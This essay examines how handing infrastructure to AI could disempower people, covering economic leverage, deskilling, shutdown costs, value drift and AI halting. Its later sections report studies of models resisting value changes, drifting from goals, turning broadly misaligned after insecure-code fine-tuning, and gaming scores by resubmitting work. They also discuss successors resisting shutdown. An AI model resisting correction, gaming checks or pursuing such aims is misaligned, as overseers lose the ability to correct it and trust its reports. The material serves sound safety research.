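The argument starts with competition. A company that checks everything its AI does will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may lose business to it. A company can also copy a trained model much faster than it can train an engineer, which takes years. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to teach it. The resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for AI to do the work.

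People then lose economic leverage. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies supply what people want largely because people have wages to spend. They also depend on workers, who can strike or leave. If AI does most of the work, wages no longer give people that purchasing power, and threatening to stop working achieves little.

Governments would also need people less. Today even a dictatorship depends on people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its security forces. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence the law, and governments could become less willing to stop them. If people came to rely on the state for income instead of wages,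 they would do so as the state stopped needing their taxes and work.

In the extreme case, the economy would divert so much land, energy and material to more profitable uses that it would stop maintaining infrastructure people need to survive. This could happen without any AI becoming indifferent to people, since each could be doing what its owner asked.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected in 2025 that AI is likely to be decentralised, with many competing systems and plenty of human owners. He added that any one person already has almost no power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit individuals. This is a good reply to the idea that AIs would gang up on people, but the argument doesn't depend on that idea, because many separate buyers can outbid a town for electricity without conspiring. Human ownership would help more, provided that it was widespread and the owners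 could still direct what they owned.

People with obedient AI advisers might see the problem coming and ask for help preventing it, but knowing about the problem wouldn't remove each company's incentive to hand over slightly more than its competitors. People would need to adopt enforceable rules while they still had enough political power to do so.

The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it may seem. Several Gulf monarchies depend little on taxing their citizens and give them little political power, but still supply them with heavily subsidised water and electricity. Norway remained a democracy after discovering oil. People can therefore lose leverage over a government and still have a very reliable water supply. However, the Gulf monarchs are people who want to avoid being overthrown, and subsidies help them do so. An AI-run state with automated security forces might not need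 to buy loyalty.

Losing influence is also different from losing necessities. If the economy grew twentyfold while people's share of it fell to a tenth of its current level, they would still have twice as much as they have now. They could easily afford chlorine, unless competition drove up the price of energy and other scarce inputs faster than their income grew. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between these outcomes, but they make a much more detailed case that people would lose influence than that they would lose necessities.

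Utilities are also partly sheltered from competition. Most customers can't choose a different water company if theirs insists on human operators, and regulators can let a utility charge for extra staff. This probably makes the handover slower than in advertising, for example, but utilities still face pressure to automate. In Britain, owners of large batteries have complained for years that the control room passes over their batteries for more expensive units. This "skip rate" fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). Some skips are necessary because the engineers have to consider limits on the network. But as the grid gains thousands of small units, people will find it harder to consider them all, and anyone who loses money from a human decision has a reason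 to want software to make it.

### Do people lose skills when machines do the work?

The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when the date of the examination determined whether doctors used the AI.

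The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced. When they worked without it afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. It may be because doctors who are used to seeing a box around each growth search less carefully without one.

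The fall in detection could have other explanations, because the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. This increase of about 74% may have left doctors more tired or hurried. The detection rate with AI was only about 25%, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Since AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, this suggests that something besides loss of skill was lowering the rate in the second period, perhaps the workload or a different mix of patients. The study is a reason to take loss of skill seriously, but it doesn't reliably estimate how large the loss is.

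Even if AI caused the whole decline, the result applies only loosely to plant operators. Searching for growths is a visual task that doctors do several times a day. A grid operator mostly monitors a working system and rarely has to make difficult decisions. Operators could lose more skill than doctors because they get so little practice, or lose it more slowly because they rehearse emergencies in simulators.

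Pilots are a closer comparison, because they also supervise automation for long periods and may suddenly have to take over. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

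*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found a clearer loss of manual skill. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The study compared different groups instead of following the same pilots over time, but the large sample and random selection make it fairly convincing.

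For plant operators, the findings about mental tasks are the most worrying. An operator can probably relearn in a few minutes which button starts a pump, but it takes much longer to learn to tell a failing pump from a failing sensor, or to know which customers a grid can safely cut off. But the pilots in both studies still flew regularly, and even the rusty ones could fly. The evidence shows that skills decline with less practice, but it is far from showing that people who work with AI become unable to do their jobs.

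A utility could get much nearer to that point by not replacing its staff. A doctor whose detection rate has fallen can practise, but a utility that hasn't trained an operator for twenty years may have nobody who remembers what to practise. NESO hopes that its scheduling adviser will reduce its reliance on scarce experts. It also lists as a benefit that software could take account of new power stations and batteries without the control room having to train staff "on their existence". This is a sensible way to save time, but staff would never learn about some of the equipment. Nobody would measure this as a loss of skill, because the staff never had the knowledge.

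### Relying on one supplier

If many utilities use the same AI, they can all lose it at once. Suppose ten utilities each use a separate AI and each AI has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten utilities use the same AI, the chance is one in a hundred.

On 20 October 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, failed. The fault was in its oldest and busiest region, in Virginia. Snapchat, the game platform Roblox, Ring doorbells and several British banks all had problems because they depended on AWS, though most of them were otherwise unrelated.

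According to Amazon, the fault began in automation that maintains a directory of network addresses. Two copies of an updating program were running at once. One was slow and replaced a new version of an important database's directory entry with an old one, which the other copy then deleted because it was out of date. The entry now had no addresses, so programs couldn't find the database, and the automation couldn't repair the mistake.

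Engineers fixed the directory in less than three hours, but full recovery took about fifteen. The system that starts new virtual computers relied on the database, and when that system came back, it had more work than it could process. Amazon had no established procedure for this, so its engineers had to work out a safe recovery as they went. They were able to because they understood the system and could still control it. Amazon then switched off the faulty automation worldwide while it worked on a fix.

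The AWS failure caused no known blackout. One reason is that American security rules make it difficult for grid operators to put critical control systems in the cloud. ERCOT lists this among the obstacles to using more machine learning, because buying enough computers of its own would be costly. The rules that protect the grid from a shared failure therefore also slow its adoption of AI, which gives operators a reason to want them changed. Operators can also come to depend on outside services through the equipment they buy. CISA and its partners warn that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and advise buyers to ask whether products can run on site without one.

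An outage is also easier to notice than a change in how an AI behaves. On 20 October everybody could see that the service had stopped. If a supplier replaced the model used by ten utilities with a version that gave maintenance a lower priority, all ten might keep running normally for months while their spare pumps wore out.

### Why switching off becomes more expensive

Switching the AI off does more harm the further the handover has gone. If the AI only advises, people lose some accuracy and have to work longer hours, but if it runs the waterworks and nobody else can, people lose their water supply.

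A simple calculation shows how this affects the decision. Let $H$ be the harm if people leave a dangerous AI running, $C$ the harm from switching it off, and $p$ the probability that it is in fact dangerous. If switching it off in time would prevent all of $H$, doing so reduces expected harm only when

$$pH > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose a dangerous AI would cause 100,000 deaths if left running. If switching it off would cause ten deaths, people should do so once they think there is more than a 0.01% chance that it is dangerous. If switching it off would cause 30,000 deaths, the chance would have to be above 30%. These figures are made up, and the calculation ignores the option of waiting for more evidence. But they show that if people depend heavily enough on an AI, even careful people could reasonably leave it running despite serious doubts about it.

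Real decisions might be worse than this, because the two kinds of harm aren't equally visible. A minister who switches off the AI will be blamed for the blackout that follows, and probably can't prove that the shutdown prevented any harm. Each week, leaving the AI on will usually look safer than switching it off.

Switching off the AI has much the same immediate effect as its withdrawal, because either way nobody is doing the upkeep. If people couldn't survive the AI's withdrawal, they couldn't safely switch it off as a precaution either. But they could choose when to switch it off, so they could wait for mild weather, fill the chemical stores, and switch off one region at a time while crews from elsewhere helped. They couldn't do any of this if the AI stopped without warning.

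The fallback that CISA and its partners recommend would reduce $C$ considerably, because a waterworks that can return to its old automatic controllers doesn't need enough people to turn every valve by hand. But somebody has to maintain the old controllers and update them whenever the plant changes. A utility that never expects to use them will be tempted to skip this work to save money, and if the AI does all the maintenance, the fallback will depend on the AI too.

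## How a self-improving AI could come to care nothing for people

An AI that runs a region's waterworks could be indifferent to the residents from the start, or it could begin with some concern for them and lose it as it redesigns itself. People can guard against an AI that never cared by testing its goals before they put it in charge. But an AI that loses its concern over time could honestly pass those tests and still stop ordering chlorine ten years later.

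### Intelligence without concern

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012, and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, and that skill doesn't determine which final goals an agent has. Making a chess program stronger makes it better at winning, but doesn't make it care whether its opponent enjoys the game.

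The "more or less" covers a few exceptions. A very simple program can't have a goal it can't represent, and an AI whose final goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Neither rules out a superintelligence indifferent to people.

Growiec and Prettner use the thesis to argue that we shouldn't expect intelligence alone to make an AI's goals compatible with human flourishing. That seems right, but the thesis is only about what is possible. Developers will try to build AIs that care about people, so the likelihood of an indifferent one depends on how those attempts could go wrong.

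### The omitted good

Developers could fail by leaving something out of the AI's goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and an AI whose goal mentions only some of them. All the features compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the AI's efforts settle on some final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level in that state. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature that its goal does mention, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

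Growiec and Prettner apply this to an economy that an AI controls. People need two kinds of goods, $C_1$ and $C_2$, but the AI maximises only $u(C_1)$, the value it places on the first kind. Both come out of the same output $Y$:

$$\dot{K} = Y - C_1 - C_2 - \delta K$$

Here $K$ is the stock of machines and other capital, $\dot{K}$ is its growth, and $\delta K$ is the part that wears out. Whatever the AI spends on $C_2$, it can't spend on $C_1$ or invest in making more $C_1$ later. It therefore sets $C_2$, which could be fresh water, to its minimum. (In a more extreme version, the AI maximises something that people have no use for, such as paperclips, and everything they need is an omitted good.)

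Suppose the AI has 100 units of output to divide and, for simplicity, invests nothing. If it values only $C_1$, it spends all 100 units on $C_1$ and none on water. This is true for any $u$ that always increases with $C_1$.

Now suppose engineers add a rule that water must get at least 10 units. The AI will provide exactly 10. If people need 15, they will die, so the rule protects them only if the engineers did not underestimate their needs.

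Engineers could instead give water some weight, $w$, in the AI's goal, so that it maximises

$$(1-w)\ln C_1 + w \ln C_2$$

With logarithmic utility, each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. At the best split, the last unit allocated to either good adds the same value, so $(1-w)/C_1 = w/C_2$, which gives $C_2 = 100w$. A weight of 10% gives 10 units of water, and a weight of 1% gives one unit. The AI never cuts water to zero, because the value of a little more water rises without limit as the supply approaches zero.

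This result depends on the logarithms. If the AI maximises the plain sum $(1-w)C_1 + wC_2$, a unit of $C_1$ is always worth more than a unit of water unless $w$ is at least one half, and water gets nothing. The table shows the outcomes if people need 5 units of water to survive:

| What the AI maximises | Other goods | Water | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ only | 100 | 0 | No |
| $C_1$ only, with a floor of 10 on water | 90 | 10 | Yes |
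| Logarithms, 10% weight on water | 90 | 10 | Yes |
| Logarithms, 1% weight on water | 99 | 1 | No |
| Plain sum, 10% weight on water | 100 | 0 | No |

So a little concern saves people only if the AI values water much more when it is scarce, and if the budget is large enough. (With 10,000 units to divide, the 1% weight would buy 100 units of water.)

The harm from an omission also depends on whether other goods can make up for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but tell the AI to maximise only revenue and engagement. In the model, the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100, so the best result for the designers is 5 on each, a total of 20. If the lowest possible score is zero, the AI ends up with about 7.1 on revenue, 7.1 on engagement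 and nothing on the others, a total of about 14.1. The higher scores on revenue and engagement partly make up for the two zeros, so the designers lose nearly 30% rather than everything. Nothing can make up for a lack of drinking water, so omitting it would be fatal.

Whether the AI has to supply water also depends on what it counts. It does if $C_1$ is the number of meals people eat, because it needs living people to eat them, but not if $C_1$ is the number of meals its factories produce.

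In practice, people giving goals to an AI that runs a waterworks might well forget the spare pumps, though nobody would forget to mention water. Suppose they judge the AI each year on its costs and on how many hours the taps ran. In most years a missing spare makes no difference to the supply, so the AI scores better by not buying one. However, people have a better chance of noticing and correcting this omission than they would if the goals had left out water.

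They may have less of a chance if the omission has no effect at first. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that can't yet separate $C_1$ from $C_2$. For example, its factories might use the same treated water as people's homes, so it couldn't neglect the homes' supply without neglecting its own. The AI would then look after people, and they would survive its takeover, only until it developed a technology to supply its factories separately. Self-improvement would probably make that happen sooner.

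Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to make the AI hold every omitted feature constant. If water started at 30 units, the AI would have to leave those alone and rearrange only the other 70. But the AI would have to avoid disturbing a huge number of things that nobody had listed. The other remedy is for people to update the goal at regular intervals, each time naming whatever matters most to them then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't stop them from updating the goal. A self-improving superintelligence might well change the world too fast, and it might resist the updates.

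The model is less informative about how today's AIs get their goals. Developers train a language model on text, on ratings of its answers and on tasks it can succeed or fail at, rather than giving it a formula like $u(C_1)$. Nobody can yet reliably determine what it ends up valuing. The theorem shows how badly a determined optimiser could treat something its goal leaves out, but not how often training produces such a goal.

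### Losing concern through self-improvement

Suppose that the developers succeed, and the AI that takes over the waterworks does care whether people have water. It then designs a successor, which designs another, and so on. Growiec and Prettner warn that these updates could change how the AI interprets its goals. "Safe water", for instance, could gradually come to mean water that passes the safety tests, and then just a good test result, which the AI could produce without any water. (That last stage would be close to wireheading, in which an agent secures its reward signal directly.)

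Even rare errors would add up over many generations. If each new generation has a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's concern for people, and none ever regains it, the chance that the concern lasts for 100 generations is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If people checked each generation and caught nine out of ten errors, the chance would rise to about 90%. But this assumes that the checks stay equally good. People would probably find each generation harder to check than the last.

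*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), however, gives a reason to expect a self-improving AI to protect the goals it already has, which is that it judges any change to itself by those goals. Suppose the AI at the waterworks is considering a faster design that would be indifferent to people. It predicts that this successor would let the taps run dry, which is bad by its current standards, so it rejects or corrects the design. An AI might still rewrite its goals in some cases, for example so that nobody could gain by blackmailing it.

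Omohundro's argument assumes that the AI has definite goals, decides for itself how it will change, can predict what a successor would value, and knows how to build one with the same values. Human researchers don't yet know how to do that last step reliably. If any one of these assumptions fails, the AI's goals could drift. They might also change without the AI deciding anything, because developers retrain it or it learns from its work.

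AI systems in late 2026 fit the assumptions behind drift better. Developers still make most of the decisions about training, and neither they nor the models can fully predict the effects. More capable systems would probably come closer to what Omohundro describes. If so, the danger of drift is greatest before an AI can protect its goals, and the goals it has when it gains that ability could last indefinitely. It would have as much reason to protect indifference to people as concern for them, so if it had become indifferent by then, people might be unable to change it back.

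Growiec and Prettner expect an AI's values to become locked in by default. As evidence, they cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues observed Claude resisting a change to its values. Claude was mostly trying to stay harmless, which is reassuring about its values at the time, but its resistance raises doubts about whether developers could correct a model with worse values.

### Experiments on how values change

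No AI has redesigned itself over many generations without human direction, so nobody has observed whether one would lose its concern for people. Researchers have instead studied whether an AI keeps to its goal during a long task, how training and experience affect its values, and whether one model can pass its traits to another.

In 2025, AI agents often strayed from their goals during long tasks. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave language models a goal and then pressured them to pursue a different one. Every model drifted to some extent. This seems to be partly because the models increasingly copied patterns in the record of the task as it grew longer.

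Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each ran a simulated investment fund and had to maximise profit, under pressure from news and stakeholder messages to favour companies with low emissions. All of them kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. The researchers then gave each model the record of an older one, GPT-4o-mini, that had drifted, and let it take over for ten more rounds. Several continued the drift, and others apparently recognised the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. In this test only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

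A new AI that took over a waterworks would inherit its predecessor's records. If they showed years of postponed repairs, it might keep postponing them. But in these experiments only the text the models were reading had changed, not their weights, so deleting the old record or starting again with clear instructions should undo much of the drift.

Changes to the weights can have broader effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims its developers hadn't intended. In some,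 the model wrote that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The same fine-tuning produced a rate of about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

The effect probably has to do with the intent that the examples implied. Betley and colleagues found no similar effect when they trained models on secure code, or on examples in which the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The model seems to have learned to act like someone who would secretly sabotage a customer's program, and to have then acted that way in other situations too.

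This is good evidence that training for one purpose can change a model's apparent values in ways nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that training could make a model indifferent to people, because the answers were malicious. Betley and colleagues also caution that answers to their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. The change seems fairly easy to reverse, since they report that another group greatly reduced the misalignment with a small amount of further training on harmless examples.

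In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of programming problems and wrote down reusable strategies. Before this, it had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With access to its notes, it refused only 54.4%, although its weights hadn't changed. In another experiment, models set themselves coding problems and trained on their attempts to solve them. Their safety scores declined gradually over 200 training steps.

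Some of these agents came close to neglecting the people they were supposed to help. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which an agent had records of what had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of them, leading models repeated what had worked before, even when it was against the interests of the user or the business. In a medical case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a gunshot patient and suggested deep breathing. This resembles an AI that keeps its own performance score high while a pump fails. However, the researchers wrote the cases to bring out this behaviour, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary work. Refusing fewer harmful requests also doesn't necessarily mean caring less about people.

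One AI can also pass traits to another through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed a model to prefer owls and had it generate number sequences. They then trained another copy of the original model on the numbers. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They repeated the experiment with a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but about 10% of the second model's answers were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the control experiments.

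So people couldn't make a successor safe just by reading its training data and deleting anything suspicious. But concern for people might spread the same way a liking for owls does. Cloud and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, a small step of training on another model's output moves a model towards that model, whatever traits it has. That could help a self-improving AI keep good values. However, the proof requires both models to start from the same weights, and in the experiments traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. An AI that designed a completely new kind of successor couldn't rely on this mechanism to preserve its values.

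### Could AI repair the damage?

AI might be able to correct these changes as well as cause them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August, describes Anthropic's work on AI agents that fix misaligned behaviour in other models. The work covered ten problems, including deception, power seeking and cheating on tasks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the research literature, proposing training methods and trying them on a small model.

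The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The best methods also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original deception score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

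The most relevant experiment for self-improvement used a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% in a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. The result is impressive, but Opus was only slightly more capable than Sonnet by the measure they used, whereas a superintelligence might be far more capable than whatever was trying to correct it.

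The results are strong evidence against the idea that errors must accumulate unchecked. Misalignment that people can measure seems increasingly easy to fix. But somebody has to know what to measure, and neglect of infrastructure could be especially hard to test for. An agent can try a fix for deception and get a score in about an hour, whereas an AI that orders too few spare transformers might do no visible harm for years. Chen and colleagues worry that harder problems may show up only in tasks that take days, which could make progress on alignment slower than on capabilities. They also didn't test whether the fixes would last through further extensive training for other purposes, which a self-improving AI would presumably undergo.

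AIs doing alignment research could also make mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if the AIs are honestly trying to help. Much alignment research involves judgements that people find hard to check, so a safety case could look convincing and still contain a serious error. The experiment with ten measurable problems largely avoids this difficulty, so it can't show that the difficulty is solvable. In that experiment, Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from those attempts.

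Current audits miss serious problems. After its models were involved in security breaches, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, and reports that one contributing problem, biased reasoning, has decreased in its more recent models. Developers can learn from a failure like this if the damage is limited and they can still retrain the model. Both conditions might fail if a superintelligence already ran the power grid.

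### Are people to AI as ants are to people?

Eden's example of the anthill in the way of a motorway shows that one being can be far more capable than another and indifferent to it. But human indifference to ants isn't much evidence that AI will be indifferent to people, because ants had no part in shaping human beings. Developers design AI systems, train them to serve people, choose which ones to keep and correct those that do harm.

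Dogs are a better comparison in this respect, because people bred them over thousands of years to be friendly and useful, and mostly succeeded. But dogs never became cleverer than their breeders or took over their own breeding. Human evolution is a less comforting comparison, because it shows that rewarding a result doesn't always produce a mind that wants it. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet plenty of people use contraception and are happy with one child or none. They ended up wanting things that used to go along with having children, such as sex, and then found ways to get them without the children.

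Developers, though, can test a model and retrain it, whereas evolution couldn't inspect people's motives or correct them when contraception appeared. Developers also want something more specific than reproductive success. These comparisons show that training can succeed or fail at producing the intended motives, but not which is more likely for a superintelligence.

### Reasons to expect concern anyway

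Some philosophers think greater intelligence would itself lead to moral concern. They argue that moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them, and that anyone who really understood them would have a reason to act on them. Peter Singer has compared reasoning to an escalator that carries people from caring about their own group to caring about strangers and animals.

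Each of those steps is controversial, and the last is probably the weakest. Some psychopaths can explain why cruelty is wrong and are cruel anyway. Human moral progress also started from sympathies that people already had, which reasoning could then extend. An AI without any such sympathies might understand the argument for helping people and do nothing about it. Even if moral truths did move it to act, the right action might be to give the resources to whichever beings could use them best, rather than to maintain cities for people.

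So far, more capable models haven't consistently behaved better in experiments. Newer models resisted goal drift better than GPT-4o-mini, but training on insecure code did more damage to GPT-4.1 than to weaker models. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was the least likely to repeat harmful habits from its records and that Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a capable model, was the most likely. This is weak evidence because none of these models is superintelligent, but it doesn't suggest that concern for people comes automatically with intelligence.

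Training on human writing gives a better reason for optimism. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people look after each other, explain what they need and condemn those who let others come to harm. As a result, a current model would usually take people's need for water into account without being told to. That makes the crudest version of the omitted-good problem, in which the AI isn't told about something vital, less of a worry than it was in 2021. The original GPT-4o also gave no misaligned answers, which shows that training can produce decent behaviour, at least on those questions.

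But the same text contains plenty of cruelty and neglect, and a model learns to imitate those too. Betley and colleagues also took a model that had learned from text but had never been trained to be a helpful assistant, and found that it gave misaligned answers after they trained it on insecure code. (They advise caution about the exact rates, because it was hard to separate misaligned answers from the insecure code itself.) Later training can evidently displace the kindness a model learns from human text. Human writing may also influence AI systems less as they learn more from trial and error and from each other's output.

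Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has argued that AI will have no drives unless people build them in. He thinks the desire to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals and isn't part of intelligence. He expects developers to give AI suitable objectives and limits. The list of estimates that Growiec and Prettner use puts his figure for the risk of human extinction from AI below 0.01%.

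Omohundro would reply that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a desire to do so. But an AI could neglect people without having those reasons. An AI with no drives of its own has no drive to look after people, so whether it maintains their water supply depends entirely on its objectives. LeCun's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI would attack people out of ambition. It is a reason to expect AI to keep maintaining the water supply only if developers choose the right objectives and those objectives survive the AI's later changes to itself.

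## How an AI in charge could stop working altogether

An AI that cared about people could still leave them without water if it stopped working. Suppose the AI at the waterworks has kept its concern for the residents through every redesign. It then replaces itself with a new version that crashes, and there is no old version to restore. Nobody orders chlorine or sends a robot to the worn pump, which is also what would happen if the AI had become indifferent.

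### Why the date matters

The fifth failure mode in Growiec and Prettner's model of an AI-controlled economy is that the AI stops working at some date, $t_{stop}$. By then, they expect it to have replaced the machines people built with new kinds, such as robotic factories and specialised computers, which people could neither operate nor maintain without it. After the AI stopped, people would have to rebuild what they could with their own labour, and might fall back to a primitive level of technology amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether humanity would survive, because that depends on the state of the world at $t_{stop}$.

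An AI that halts on its first day does almost no harm, because the old machines and the people who ran them are still there. A later halt does more harm because the AI has replaced more of the equipment. Suppose each year it replaces 5% of the remaining human-built equipment with machines only it can maintain. After five years people could still run 77% of the equipment, after 14 years about half, and after 50 years 8%.

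People could lose the ability to run whole plants much sooner than those percentages suggest. If a waterworks needs ten pieces of equipment and the AI replaces them at random, the chance that people can still run all ten after five years is $0.77^{10}$, or about 8%. (These numbers are made up, and people could sometimes bypass a machine they couldn't run.) So a software fault that might cause a bad week in the AI's first year might be catastrophic in its fiftieth, because people could run far fewer plants without it.

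### Software faults and failed updates

Turchin and Denkenberger list some causes of halting that are ordinary engineering risks. The more often an AI rewrites its own code, the more faults it is likely to introduce. Its first programmers might also have left faults that have no effect until much later. Testing can't find every fault, because the number of possible internal states grows so fast with the system's size. A system with just 300 yes-or-no settings has about $10^{90}$ possible combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An AI in a race with other AIs might also accept a new version of itself that it hadn't tested properly.

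However, engineers avoid having to test every combination by dividing software into parts that can affect each other only in limited ways. They test the parts, and sometimes prove that a part has a particular property. A superintelligence should be much better at this than people, so its rewrites might remove more faults than they add. Whether it became more or less reliable would depend on how fast its skill at finding faults grew compared with its complexity.

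Hardware can fail too. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, considers an AI whose friendliness depends on a single bit, which a cosmic ray could flip. One flipped bit probably gave a candidate 4,096 extra votes in a Belgian election in 2003. But computers can use error-correcting memory, which repairs single flips automatically, and Yampolskiy calls the scenario statistically very unlikely.

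A failed handover from one version to the next seems more worrying. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI that rewrites itself completely has to test the new version, stop the old one and start the new one. It might lose control of its surroundings in between. In July 2022 a mistake during a network upgrade at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off more than 12 million customers, many of them for about a day. Rogers' engineers took longer to find the fault because they needed the failed network to get access. An AI could have the same problem if it couldn't restart without the regional grid.

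The usual precaution is to keep the old version running until the new one has proved reliable, perhaps testing it in one region at a time. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that this could be dangerous too, because a new version that doesn't want its parent to switch it off might resist, and it would have roughly the same resources as the parent. Ordinary software has no preferences about being switched off, so engineers' experience with it may not carry over.

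### Finishing the task

An AI might also stop because it has finished the task its designers gave it. This could happen if it maintained infrastructure only as a means to complete that task, but shouldn't happen if its goal was upkeep itself, which never ends. For example, if engineers ask an AI to develop a working fusion reactor, it might maintain the regional grid only because its laboratory needs the power. Once the reactor works, the AI has no further reason to maintain anything. Designers can prevent this by making upkeep a goal in its own right, with no end date, but they have to anticipate the problem before the AI finishes.

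### Conclusions that undermine the AI's goals

The most speculative cause Turchin and Denkenberger propose is "philosophical landmines", ideas that might make an AI halt, loop forever or become dangerous. For example, an AI might notice that no observation can prove a goal is worth pursuing, decide that its own goals are arbitrary, and stop. They think this is especially likely if the AI can modify its goals.

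An agent doesn't have to prove that its goals are correct to act on them. Many people accept that nobody can derive values from facts, and they still go to work. An AI that wanted to keep the taps running would reject halting because it wouldn't keep them running. Being unable to justify its goals would stop an AI only if it already had the goal of never acting without justification.

If the universe already contains infinite value, nothing an AI does changes the total, so an AI that maximises the total has no reason to prefer repairing a pump to leaving it broken. Unable to rank its options, it might halt, or it might pick one at random, which would be almost as bad for the water supply. Designers could avoid the problem by having the AI consider only the difference its actions make, although philosophers disagree about how to do this in general.

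Another possible problem comes from mathematical logic. A reasoning system can't in general prove that everything it proves is true, so an AI might be unable to prove that a successor that reasons the same way is trustworthy. If it insisted on proof, it would probably keep its current version rather than halt. None of these problems is impossible, but no AI is known to have halted because of one.

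### What the halting problem shows

Turchin and Denkenberger go too far when they cite Alan Turing's halting problem as a reason why nobody, including the AI itself, can predict whether the AI will halt. The theorem, which goes back to a paper Turing wrote in 1936, shows that no single method can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of what the method predicted, so the method would be wrong about that program.

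It is easy to tell whether many particular programs will halt. A program that counts to ten will, while one that endlessly repeats "read the sensor, adjust the pump" will run for as long as the hardware works. Engineers can still choose designs whose behaviour they can prove, despite the theorem. The theorem also doesn't show how likely an AI is to halt, since it would be true even if no AI ever did.

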